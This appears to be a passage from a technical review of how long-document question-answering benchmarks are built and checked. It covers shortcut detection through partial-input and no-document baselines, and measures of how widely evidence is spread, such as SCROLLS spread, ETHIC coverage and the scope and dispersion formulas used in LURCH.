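| Version of MuSiQue | Single-paragraph model (F1) | Model that never sees the question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 |
| No check that steps are connected | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 69.5 |

The shortcut in the last row arises because many composed questions share a step. A random split puts the same steps in the training and test sets, so models can memorise them, however carefully the questions are designed. Trivedi and colleagues avoided this by keeping steps, answers and paragraphs that appear in the test set out of the training set.

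Even a flawless MuSiQue question can be answered from two to four paragraphs, which a system that runs one search per step can collect from a text of any length. Designers of long-document benchmarks can, however, use MuSiQue's method of removing each supposed dependency and checking whether the question can still be answered.

### What a partial-input result proves

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it didn't. The best model they tested that read both sentences labelled 93.4% of the easy pairs correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaway words. The split alone doesn't show this, because pairs with an obvious giveaway may also be easier to label by comparing the two sentences.

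Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context when they could answer without it. They took examples that a model could label from one part of the input or from simple word patterns, left that part alone, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the context describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding it in a desert. They edited the context to put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer.

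They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task, and tested them on RoBERTa, which had been trained on the original data with all its giveaways. The model got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, so it usually used the context. The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where it got 42% right, which they overlook in their summary of the results.

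A successful partial-input test therefore proves that a system can solve the item without the intended skill. To show that a particular model takes the shortcut, researchers have to change the cue or the context and see whether the model's answer changes too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where a recorded run went wrong. It moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so only the cue can explain a changed answer.

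Showing that a shortcut exists is often enough for a benchmark designer, because a correct answer to an item with a known shortcut is poor evidence of the skill being tested, whether or not the model used the shortcut.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if models given only part of the input fail on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs such a dataset by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral and A with F means contradiction, and the other code words are arranged so that none of them reveals the label by itself. A model that sees only one sentence can only guess the label, but a model that sees both can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

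They found a milder version of this shortcut in real data. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs that had looked hard because the first model got them wrong. For the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the added noun was "camera". People in captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly chose contradiction. Neither sentence had to give away the answer by itself. Similarly, a long-document question that no single passage can answer may still have a shortcut that combines two passages.

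### Shortcuts in newer benchmarks

These problems persisted as models improved. MMMU-Pro (2024) is a benchmark of questions about images, with ten options per question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on it from the options alone, without the image or the question. Random guessing would get 10%. To reach 51% by identifying some answers and guessing the rest at random, a model would have to identify about 46% of them. The paper also suggests that the growing use of language models to write the options makes such shortcuts more common, which is a concern for anyone who generates long-document questions that way.

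Models that reason before answering can also beat chance from the options alone, without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds this on the widely used benchmarks ARC and MMLU, even when "I don't know" is one of the choices. Much longer reasoning did not significantly improve these scores for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models don't seem to rely on long reasoning to work out the missing question.

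A model can answer a multiple-choice question from its options alone by using knowledge, such as rejecting three options that are factually false, or by using a shortcut, such as picking the longest option. To look for shortcuts, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, has three strong models answer each question from its options and takes a majority vote. Models did much better on the questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on the ones the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts. A designer who deleted every question that models can answer from the options might throw out many sound ones.

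Memorised facts are a growing problem for multi-hop datasets. Researchers still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, evaluates models on all 2,417 answerable questions in the dataset's development set. But MuSiQue's questions come from Wikipedia, and the models used to screen them in 2021 had memorised far fewer facts than current ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) therefore tests its models on CofCA as well as HotpotQA and MuSiQue. CofCA consists of questions from such datasets that other researchers rewrote by hand to remove facts a model could have memorised.

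## Measuring how much of a document an answer draws on

MuSiQue joins single-step questions into multi-step ones, so it has a record of which paragraphs each question depends on. No such record exists for a question about a novel or a government report, so researchers try to estimate how much of the document the evidence takes up and how far apart the pieces of evidence are.

### The spread of word pairs in SCROLLS

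Shaham and colleagues assembled *SCROLLS* from seven existing datasets. They chose only datasets with naturally long texts and gave priority to tasks that involve combining information from different parts of a text.

The first criterion was partly a response to Long Range Arena, a 2021 benchmark for models that take long inputs. Only two of its five datasets contain natural language, and models read those texts byte by byte, so each letter usually takes up a whole token. The benchmark also cuts each text off at 4,000 bytes, or less than 1,000 words. Shaham and colleagues object that the resulting inputs are long but lack the long-range connections of a long text.

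They also had doubts about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, because the nearest text is usually enough to make that prediction. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) proposes directly measuring how much text is enough by finding the shortest stretch of immediately preceding text from which a model confidently predicts the right token.

| Dataset | Texts | Average length (words) | Task |
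|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | US government reports | 7,886 | Write the executive summary |
| SummScreenFD | Transcripts of TV episodes | 5,598 | Write a recap |
| QMSum | Transcripts of meetings | 9,497 | Summarise what was said on a given topic |
| Qasper | Papers on language processing | 3,629 | Answer questions |
| NarrativeQA | Books and film scripts | 51,653 | Answer questions |
| QuALITY | Stories and articles | 4,193 | Answer multiple-choice questions |
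| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | 1,706 | Decide whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither |

To check the second criterion, Shaham and colleagues calculated a spread for each example. They split the correct answer into pairs of neighbouring words, find where each pair first appears in the document, and take the standard deviation of those positions. If *k* pairs first appear at positions *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, with mean *m*, then

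spread = √( ((*x*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*x*ₖ − *m*)²) / *k* )

Suppose an answer has three pairs, which first appear at words 100, 200 and 600. The mean position is 300, so the distances from the mean are 200, 100 and 300. Their squares add up to 140,000. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a spread of about 216 words.

In SQuAD and Natural Questions, two popular datasets with short answers, the spread is typically under five words. In the question-answering and contract datasets of SCROLLS, it is usually hundreds of words, although many NarrativeQA answers have pairs that are close together. The summaries in SCROLLS have 1.5 to 2 times the spread of those in a widely used collection of arXiv papers and their abstracts.

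The comparison with SQuAD is less impressive than it looks. SQuAD answers are copied from the passage, so their word pairs normally sit side by side. Common word pairs can also inflate the spread of any answer. Suppose someone asks what the ferry captain paid for in December, and the answer is "repair of the shaft", a phrase on the December page that starts at word 3,400 of the log. If the measure used those positions, the spread would be less than one word. But it counts only the first appearance of each pair, and "of the" probably appears on the first page, say at word 12. The positions are then 3,400, 12 and 3,402, and the spread is about 1,598 words, even though one phrase answers the question.

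The measure can also miss evidence that is spread out. The answer to the question about monthly rises is "seven", which contains no word pairs, even though it depends on every page. Shaham and colleagues had this problem with ContractNLI, where the answer is a label, so they measured the spread of the statement being labeled instead. The spread is therefore a reasonable first look at a dataset of summaries, but it depends on where the answer's wording appears in the document, and the evidence may be elsewhere.

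### Whether reading more of the text helps

Shaham and colleagues also trained two models on the tasks. BART, which can read up to 1,024 tokens, received only the beginning of each document and had an average score of 29.01. A version of Longformer, a model designed for long inputs, received up to 16,384 tokens and had an average score of 29.16.

Shaham and colleagues suspect that Longformer was under-trained, so this near-tie may not mean that the tasks are local, or even that the beginning of the document is usually enough. When Longformer got the same 1,024 tokens as BART, it scored 27.06, almost two points below BART, so it was the weaker model even with equal input. It had started from BART's parameters with no further pretraining on long texts. It clearly beat BART only on GovReport and NarrativeQA, the two datasets with the most training examples.

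A follow-up, *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models* (Ivgi, Shaham and Berant, 2022), largely supports them. It had BART read a document in overlapping chunks of 256 tokens. BART's encoder, which reads the input, processed each chunk separately along with the question. Its decoder, which writes the output, could then draw on all the chunks. The average score rose from 30.6 with the first 1,024 tokens to 35.4 with up to 16,000. The paper's own Longformer, in which every token of the question could interact with the whole text, reached 33.6. The near-tie in SCROLLS therefore reflects how its Longformer was set up more than it reflects the tasks.

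A higher score with more text doesn't show that the questions need the whole document. If one passage on page 9 answers a question, a model that reads only the first two pages will fail and one that reads the first ten can succeed, even though the question needs only that passage.

Ivgi and colleagues varied the chunk size while keeping the total input the same. On every dataset, the best size was 256 tokens or less. This suggests that models can interpret most of the text from its immediate surroundings. However, the decoder could still combine information from distant chunks, which a system that merges separate answers can't always do.

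QuALITY, whose designers used timed readers to find the harder questions, was the exception to the gains from longer input. The smaller BART model scored 32.5 on it with the beginning of the text and 29.7 with the longer input. Ainslie, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *CoLT5*, reached 48.1 with a larger model built for long inputs, so BART was probably too weak to answer most of the questions even with the evidence in its input. BART's scores therefore can't establish whether the questions depend on the rest of the story.

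None of these experiments covers a whole book either. Ainslie and colleagues report a median length of 57,829 tokens for NarrativeQA texts, so an input of 16,384 tokens contains about 28% of a text that long.

### Counting the necessary chunks

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, measure the evidence without relying on the wording of the answer. They split the document into chunks of up to 512 tokens and show each one to GPT-4o with the question, but without the rest of the document. GPT-4o marks the chunk 1 if a reader should take it into account to answer the question, and 0 otherwise. The information coverage is the share of chunks marked 1:

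information coverage = chunks marked necessary / all chunks

Averaged over each benchmark, coverage ranged from 9.6% for LooGLE to 56.1% for ZeroSCROLLS, a successor to SCROLLS. Lee and colleagues then built a benchmark, also called ETHIC, with an average of 91.0%. Its 1,986 examples use books, parliamentary debates, medical studies and legal cases, and there are four kinds of task:

- listing every name or number of a certain kind
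- summarising each section
- putting shuffled summaries of the text back in order
- picking out the studies that belong in a particular review, or the passages that cite a particular case

High coverage rules out a pipeline that keeps only a few chunks, but it doesn't rule out reading every chunk separately. Lee and colleagues produced the answers to the listing task that way. They had GPT-4o list the names or numbers in chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, then merged the lists and removed duplicates. In a check of 100 chunks from each domain, the lists agreed with human labels at F1 scores of 95.2 to 99.0. GPT-4o scored 49.5 on the same task with the full document in its context window. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the first are for single chunks and the second is for whole documents, but they suggest that chunking would work very well for this task.

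The other tasks look vulnerable too. A system can summarise one section at a time, and it can sort shuffled summaries by searching for the chunk each one describes. It can also compare each study separately with the review's description.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did worse on their high-coverage tasks than on low-coverage questions about the same documents. That comparison controls for the documents, but the high-coverage tasks often require long outputs, and the models tended to repeat themselves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the difficulty of reading long inputs from that of writing long outputs.

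Judging each chunk alone can also underestimate coverage. In the question about the animal that the Congo reserve protects, the paragraph on the bonobo contains the answer but doesn't mention the reserve, so a judge who sees only that paragraph has no reason to mark it. Lee and colleagues themselves raise this problem with multi-step questions.

Coverage also depends on chunk size. If each page of the ferry log is one chunk, the question about monthly rises needs all twelve chunks, so coverage is 100%. But if each passenger figure takes about ten tokens, the evidence is only about 120 of the 4,800 tokens, or 2.5%.

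### Formulas for scope, dispersion and depth

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, count evidence in tokens. They turn the two axes that Goldman and colleagues described into formulas, and add a third property, reasoning depth. Let *L* be the length of the document, *S* the total length of the evidence passages, and *H* the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last one, including both. Then

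scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Scope is the share of the document that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Dispersion is 0 when the evidence is one continuous block, and 1 when the evidence includes the document's first and last tokens but not everything between them.

Suppose a document of 100,000 tokens has two evidence passages of 300 tokens each, one starting at token 10,000 and the other at token 80,000. The passages total 600 tokens (*S*), so the scope is 0.6%. The stretch from the start of the first passage to the end of the second, at token 80,299, is 70,300 tokens (*H*). The dispersion is (70,300 − 600) / (100,000 − 600), or about 0.70.

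The table shows what happens when more passages of the same length are added between those two. Of the last two columns, which are not part of Qin and colleagues' method, one applies the standard deviation from SCROLLS to the starting positions, and the other counts how many of ten equal parts of the document contain evidence.

| Starting positions of the passages | Scope | Dispersion | Standard deviation | Tenths with evidence |
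|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 80,000 | 0.6% | 0.701 | 35,000 | 2 |
| 10,000, 45,000 and 80,000 | 0.9% | 0.700 | 28,577 | 3 |
| 10,000, 10,500 and 80,000 | 0.9% | 0.700 | 32,881 | 2 |
| Every 5,000 tokens from 10,000 to 80,000 | 4.5% | 0.689 | 21,602 | 8 |

Dispersion depends almost entirely on the two outermost passages, so a document with evidence only at its two ends gets nearly the same value as one with evidence throughout. The standard deviation falls as evidence fills the middle, so a designer who wanted a high value would do better to leave the middle empty. Counting how many tenths of the document contain evidence gives a higher value to the document with evidence throughout.

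Dispersion is therefore close to 1 both for comparing the ferry's passenger numbers in January and December, which is a local question, and for counting the monthly rises. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DocScope*, a benchmark of questions about illustrated documents, that questions get harder when the evidence is far apart and falls into several clusters. Dispersion measures the distance but not the number of clusters.

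Qin and colleagues measure depth by drawing the route from evidence to answer as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as looking up a fact or comparing two values, and arrows show which operations depend on which. Depth is the number of nodes on the longest path to the answer. In their example, a reader has to work out which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, by looking up both release years and comparing them. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the longest path contains one lookup and the comparison, giving a depth of two.

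Extra lookups don't add depth if they can run in parallel. Counting monthly rises has a depth of three (look up the figures, compare neighbouring months, count the rises), whether the log covers one year or a hundred. Depth is therefore a poor guide to whether a question needs the whole document, though it may help explain why models answer the question incorrectly.

Depth is also the least certain of the three measurements. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra drew graphs for every question from the answer and the evidence, and the two models' graphs had the same depth for 65.6% of questions. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's graphs after two people compared a sample of 40 pairs and, when they had a preference, mostly chose Gemini's.

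### What the measurements found

Qin and colleagues applied the formulas to LURCH, a collection they made from existing benchmarks. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17. They required English texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens that had not been artificially lengthened, and left out sources with mainly single-fact questions. They also dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the document.

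Even after this selection, the median question's evidence made up 0.66% of its document. In a document of median length (103,000 tokens), that would be about 680 tokens, or less than two pages of the ferry log. Only 11% of questions had their evidence in one continuous block. Among the others, the median dispersion was 0.39.

They tested four models with the full document in the context window: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. They then used a regression to estimate how the score changes with each property, holding the other properties, the source benchmark and the model constant. In the table, "low" and "high" mean the 25th and 75th percentiles within a source benchmark, and all changes are in percentage points.

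| Property | Change in score from low to high | Effect of a longer document when the property is low | Effect of a longer document when the property is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | −1.66 | | |
| Scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Extra length therefore lowered the models' scores more when the evidence was widely dispersed, by 2.01 points compared with 1.13. The difference for scope was about the same size, but the difference for depth could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense if extra text does more harm when it separates pieces of evidence that a model has to connect.

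Scores fell by only two points on dispersed evidence, a small decline that Qin and colleagues describe as sharp. The three properties together reduce the error in predicting scores by only 0.58% when the prediction already uses the source benchmark, model and document length. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher with broader scope. Because Qin and colleagues compared different questions, the properties may also be proxies for something else that makes a question hard. A stronger test would keep the question and evidence fixed and change only the surrounding text, as Qin and colleagues suggest for future work.

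They also report that questions are harder when all three properties are moderately high (164 questions, scoring 5.4 points below average) than when only one is extreme (345 questions, scoring 2.8 points below). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result is tentative but worth following up.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

These measurements depend on marking the right evidence. Evidence is sufficient if a reader can answer the question from it alone, and a passage is necessary if removing it from the document makes the question unanswerable. In the ferry log, the twelve monthly figures are sufficient for the question about rises, but if the captain's closing remark also states the answer, none of them is necessary. An annotator who marked the figures would then record evidence on every page, even though one sentence is enough to answer the question.

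Qin and colleagues tested only whether the selected passages were sufficient to answer each question. They used the source benchmark's marked evidence where it existed. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the document in chunks and copied out any passage that might be useful, even if only loosely related to the question. They expanded each passage to the full paragraph or table. Gemini 3.7 Flash then tried to answer from those passages alone, and they kept the question if it succeeded in all three attempts. They acknowledge that the passages may include more than the question needs.

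The marked evidence in the source benchmarks may also be too broad. HotpotQA supplies 1,663 of the questions, about a quarter of the total. Qin and colleagues used a version that adds full Wikipedia articles to the original input, and they counted all of the original input as evidence. If that input was the standard set of ten paragraphs, eight of them were distractors. Min and colleagues found that even the two intended paragraphs are often more than a reader needs.

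The amount of text sufficient to answer a question is therefore an upper limit on how much the question needs. If 680 tokens are enough to answer a question about a 103,000-token document, the question doesn't need the rest, and finding a smaller sufficient set would only strengthen that conclusion. This makes the low median in LURCH fairly convincing. A high figure, such as ETHIC's 91%, is much weaker evidence that a question needs that much text, because there may be a smaller sufficient set that nobody has marked.

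Human annotators can also mark more pages than a question needs, since they record the evidence they found. Thirteen annotators marked the evidence for DocScope's 1,124 questions, whose documents average 51 pages. They marked a single page for 397 questions (35.3%) and several pages for 649, while the other 78 had no answer in the document. The single-page count is reliable, but some of the 649 may need only one page.

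*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating test questions about companies' documents, tests separately whether the marked evidence is sufficient to answer a question and whether each piece is necessary. It first gives a model only the marked evidence. If the model answers correctly, it removes one piece of evidence at a time and records how often the answer becomes wrong.

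The results depend on which model does the reading and how large the pieces are. If two passages both state the answer, removing one piece at a time makes each passage look unnecessary, because the model can use the other, even though it needs one of them. A designer who finds low necessity should therefore remove groups of passages before concluding that the question needs no evidence from the document.

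### Questions that the filter removes

LURCH's check also affects which questions end up in the collection. For sources without marked evidence, a question is kept only if one model can pick out passages in advance and another can answer from them. This tends to remove questions that depend on details whose relevance only becomes clear later, which are the most useful ones for a benchmark meant to defeat retrieval. For example, a model that copies out useful passages about the mate's September dive may leave out the broken leg in April.

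Qin and colleagues' filtering left only five of the 662 examples in ETHIC's original ordering and attribution tasks, and they dropped both tasks. Many of the debate and medical examples were probably too short to qualify. But examples in the book ordering task average 94,403 tokens and those in the law attribution task average 56,905, so length is unlikely to explain most of the losses there. Some questions may also have failed because Gemini 3.7 Flash couldn't solve them even with all the evidence, which would make the remaining collection easier as well as more local.

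The median of 0.66% therefore describes the questions in LURCH well, but it is a poor estimate of how much evidence long-document questions need in general. The selection choices don't all bias the figure in the same direction, since leaving out sources that ask for single facts should have raised it.

A designer can avoid the filter by checking every chunk and keeping the question whatever the result. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets for training models on long documents. For each example, a model reads every chunk and marks the sentences that support the given answer, which takes about 100 calls.

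On average, 12.1% of a document's chunks contained evidence for the answer. The number of such chunks grew roughly as the document's length to the power of 0.15, so a document ten times as long had only about 1.4 times as many, and the share of the document containing evidence was about a seventh as large.

These are training examples, and the method finds what supports an existing answer, which may be less than a good answer would need. But benchmark designers can run the same check on their own questions. For the question about monthly rises, ten times as many log pages means ten times as many pages with evidence. If the evidence for a question grows by only 40%, the longer documents mostly add text for the model to search through.

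## Tests that withhold part of the document

Counting the chunks that contain evidence, as in LongForge, relies on a model to identify the evidence. A designer can avoid relying on that judgement by removing text from the document, asking the same questions again and checking which ones models still answer correctly. Each way of removing text detects a different shortcut.

| What the model gets | What a high score points to |
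|---|---|
| The question, but no document | Memory of the document, general knowledge or clues in the question |
| Only the answer options | Clues in the wording of the options |
| The first or last few thousand tokens | Answers that sit at one end of the document |
| One chunk at a time | Local questions |
| The whole text in shuffled order | Questions that don't depend on sequence |
| Only the marked evidence | Questions that don't need the rest of the document |

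As with short texts, a high score proves that a shortcut exists, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the model may have been too weak to use it.

### No document at all

Besides GPT-4o, Bai and colleagues tested four other models on LongBench v2 without the documents.

| Model | Score with the document | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2% | 26.2% |
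| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 33.1% |

The paper describes most of the no-document scores as comparable to random guessing, which is fair for the three lowest. On 503 questions, scores from pure guessing have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so 27.6% is consistent with guessing, but GPT-4o's 33.1% is more than four standard deviations above 25%. However, the right answer is C for about 30% of the questions, so a system that always chose C would match Qwen's score. Randomizing the order of the options removes this problem.

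Refusals have the opposite effect and lower the no-document score. GLM-4-Plus scored 6.1% without the document on the 33 questions about tables and graphs, or two correct answers, when guessing would give about eight. It probably declined to choose an option for many of them. Bai and colleagues publish a version of their main results that gives such responses 25% credit, but the no-document scores in the table don't include that credit, so some may be too low.

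To compare scores from tests with different numbers of options, designers can correct for guessing. If *s* is the score and *g* is the score expected from guessing, then

corrected score = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With four options, *g* is 0.25. GPT-4o's corrected score is 33.5% with the document and 10.8% without it, so about a third of its margin over chance remained without the document.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. A model that always rules out two options and guesses between the other two would score 50%, which the formula converts to 33%, even though it never knew an answer. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports results that suggest the formula can also be too harsh. Its questions have two possible answers, and people checked whether each correct answer came with sound reasoning. Human readers got 82% of the questions right,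 which the formula reduces to 64%, but they gave both a correct answer and sound reasoning on 79%. The readers' wrong answers were mostly honest mistakes, so there were few lucky guesses to subtract.

### Memory in newer models

The five models Bai and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so their no-document scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. PRELUDE allows a comparison between models on the same questions. Each question presents an invented backstory for a character in a novel, and the model decides whether it is consistent with the book. Yu and colleagues argue that this limits memorisation because the backstories are new, but the benchmark uses existing novels, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Rebecca*.

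On 100 of these questions, GPT-4o got 59.7% right without the book and Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini did worse (63.3%) when it was given retrieved passages from the book. Newer models don't always score higher without the book, since o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that came out after GPT-4o, got 50.7%. A model's score without the book probably depends mostly on how much of the novel it remembers.

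Benchmarks from 2026 report very different no-document scores, depending on where their material comes from:

- *CL-bench* (2026) uses material that experts wrote or took from obscure sources. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks.
- *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests data analysis. Without the data files, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.72 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.24.
- *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) asks about records of an agent's past work on websites. The best model without the records scored 14.1%, although the instructions were to answer "unknown" instead of guessing.
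- *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it on questions about single documents.
- *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026) reports that a model answered 44.1% of a set of literary questions from memory.

The examples in MGAL help explain the middle of this range. Without the document, a model still gave the correct target date for a malaria goal, 2030, but it answered "many" where the document named exactly two obstacles. The 44.1% is uncertain because the automatic judge returned no verdict on 45 of that model's 104 answers. The percentage matches 26 correct out of the remaining 59. If all the unjudged answers were wrong, the score would be 25%.

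These benchmarks have different questions and formats, so they can't show whether models' memory is improving. A designer who uses well-known texts should rerun the no-document test with every new model, because newer models may be able to answer questions from memory that 2024 models could not.

Invented text largely removes the problem. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LongBioBench, a set of questions about fictional biographies. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both failed its simplest task when they were given the questions without the biographies. That check covered only two small models and one task, but no model can have memorised facts about people who don't exist. Guessing could still work on other tasks in the benchmark. For example, a model that has to put two people in order of age will be right half the time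 without reading anything.

A typical question asks for a person's hobby, and a single sentence in the text gives the answer, so the two models' failure doesn't mean the task needs the whole text.

### Options, titles and shuffled comments

Liu and colleagues ran several of these tests on LongSocialBench, including the options-only and question-only tests mentioned earlier. The benchmark's online discussions have a median length of about 73,000 tokens. The scores below are averages over 18 models, and the last column shows them after the correction for guessing.

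| What the models got | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 31.5% | 8.7% |
| Question without the discussion | 38.0% | 17.3% |
| Title and opening post, without the replies | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| All the comments in shuffled order | 40.4% | 20.5% |
| Full discussion | 43.9% | 25.2% |

Some clues evidently remained even though the question writers followed rules against giveaways. They worded the answer options similarly, based the wrong ones on plausible misreadings, and searched the web to check whether the answers could be found there.

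The score was lower with the title and opening post than with the question alone, which is odd because the extra text should add clues. Liu and colleagues ran each test on a subset of the questions, while the 43.9% comes from the full benchmark, so the mix of questions may account for differences of a few points.

Shuffling the comments lowered the score by only 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the organisation of the discussion matters, and it must matter for some questions. One question is at which position in the longest reply chain the conversation permanently leaves the subject of audio quality. Nobody could answer that from shuffled comments unless each comment still named the one it replied to. But another question is which reply turns a complaint about confused commenters back on the people complaining, and the answer to that doesn't depend on the order of the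 replies.

Averaging over both kinds of question hides the difference, so designers should report shuffling results separately for questions about sequence. They should also check that models can answer those questions when the text is in order. Even with the full discussion, the 18 models averaged only 43.0% on questions about change over time, which left little room for shuffling to lower their scores.

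Liu and colleagues also withheld the answer options and kept everything else, so the models had to write a short answer. Accuracy on the same questions fell by 7.6 points. If the models had known 25.2% of the answers and guessed the rest, removing the options would have lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The drop may have been smaller because many of the answers are small counts or positions in a chain, which a model can guess without seeing the options.

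The ranking of the 18 models stayed the same, with a rank correlation of 1.00. This supports using multiple choice to compare models, but it doesn't show that the questions need the discussion, because models that read better may also be better at using clues. The perfect match is a little surprising, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 0.1 points apart on the full benchmark, and chance would normally swap at least one pair that close.

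To check whether models were answering from memory, Liu and colleagues compared old discussions with new ones. The models averaged 43.6% on Stack Exchange pages from 2008 to 2018, which training data could easily include, and 44.9% on Hacker News threads from early 2026. The older pages gave no visible advantage. But the two sites are very different, with reply chains that reach an average depth of 2.0 on Stack Exchange and 12.9 on Hacker News. Asking the questions without the discussions, separately for each site, would be a better check.

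### Only the beginning or the end

A model that reads only the first part of a document can reveal position bias, as the truncated baselines in SCROLLS were able to do. An example from 2024 involves LoCo, a benchmark in which embedding models have to find the right long document for a query. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LONGEMBED*, tested E5-Base, which reads 512 tokens and ignores the rest. It scored above 85% on three of the eight publicly available tasks. (The measure, nDCG, rises as the right document gets closer to the top of the list.)

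Zhu and colleagues conclude that the key information in LoCo is unevenly distributed. In three of its tasks, the openings contained enough to tell the documents apart. But finding a document is easier than answering a question about it, since a title or first paragraph often reveals the subject. Question-answering benchmarks may have the same weakness, but their designers still have to run the test on their own questions to find out.

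Testing a model on the first part, the last part and a stretch from the middle, all of the same length, is better than testing it on the opening alone. In the ferry log, a model that reads only the first pages would miss the captain's closing remark, so the question about monthly rises would look sound.

Bai and colleagues' main results include an unplanned test of this kind, because they cut out the middle of any document that was too long for a model's window. The 108 longest inputs have more than 128,000 words each, or roughly 170,000 tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window missed at least a quarter of each. Qwen2.5 72B still scored 41.7% on them, slightly more than its 39.4% overall. Corrected for guessing, the 41.7% becomes about 22%, so the model seems to have answered a fair number of these questions without the middle of the text. The comparison with its overall score is rough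 because the kinds of task differ between length groups.

### Comparing question by question

In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a benchmark that combines past conversations with long documents, a model that read 4,096 tokens had an overall F1 score of 0.317, and one that read 60,000 had nearly the same score, 0.323. On questions about the documents alone, the shorter input did better, by 0.339 to 0.318. The paper attributes this to the known tendency of models to overlook information deep inside a long input. Alternatively, the first 4,096 tokens may be enough for most of the questions that these models can answer at all.

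Comparing the results on each question would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model gets 32 of 100 questions right with the short input and 32 with the long one. If they are the same 32, the extra text did not help. If only ten are the same, the model gained 22 correct answers with the long input but got 22 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the short one. In that case, the benchmark may contain 22 questions that need the later text, and the model has a separate problem with long inputs.

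Some of those changes will be luck, so the designer has to run each condition more than once. Repeated runs matter even more when deciding which questions to delete. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing will get a quarter of the questions right in a single run without the document, and deleting them all would lose a quarter of the sound questions. If the designer instead deletes only questions that the model gets right three times in a row, with the options in a new random order each time, just 1 in 64 will be lost to guessing by position.

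### Only the evidence

Giving a model only the marked evidence sets a reference point for what it can do without having to find anything. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines this with the no-document test on the same questions. If *N* is the score with no evidence, *F* the score with the full document and *E* the score with the evidence alone, then

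share recovered = (*F* − *N*) / (*E* − *N*)

Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the document, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. If both would score 0.80 with the evidence alone, the first achieves 0.50 of a possible gain of 0.70, or 71%, and the second 0.10 of a possible 0.30, or 33%. Correcting all three scores for guessing doesn't change these percentages, because the correction cancels out. The percentage is meaningless if the evidence doesn't raise the score, which can happen when a model already knows the answers.

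A share above 100% is the most interesting result for a benchmark designer. It means the model scored higher with the full document than with only the marked evidence, which suggests that the annotators left out something useful. In the ferry log, an annotator might mark the September passenger figure and overlook the June entry that changed how the captain counts return trips. A share below 100% mostly reflects the model's difficulty finding or using the evidence in a long text. Xia found such losses in synthetic tests that kept the evidence the same and changed only the surrounding text.

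On LongSocialBench, models averaged 43.9% with the full discussion and 55.0% when Liu and colleagues also supplied the scope of the evidence. If we take 38.0% as the score without the discussion, the full discussion alone added 5.9 points, roughly 35% of the 17-point gain with the scope supplied.

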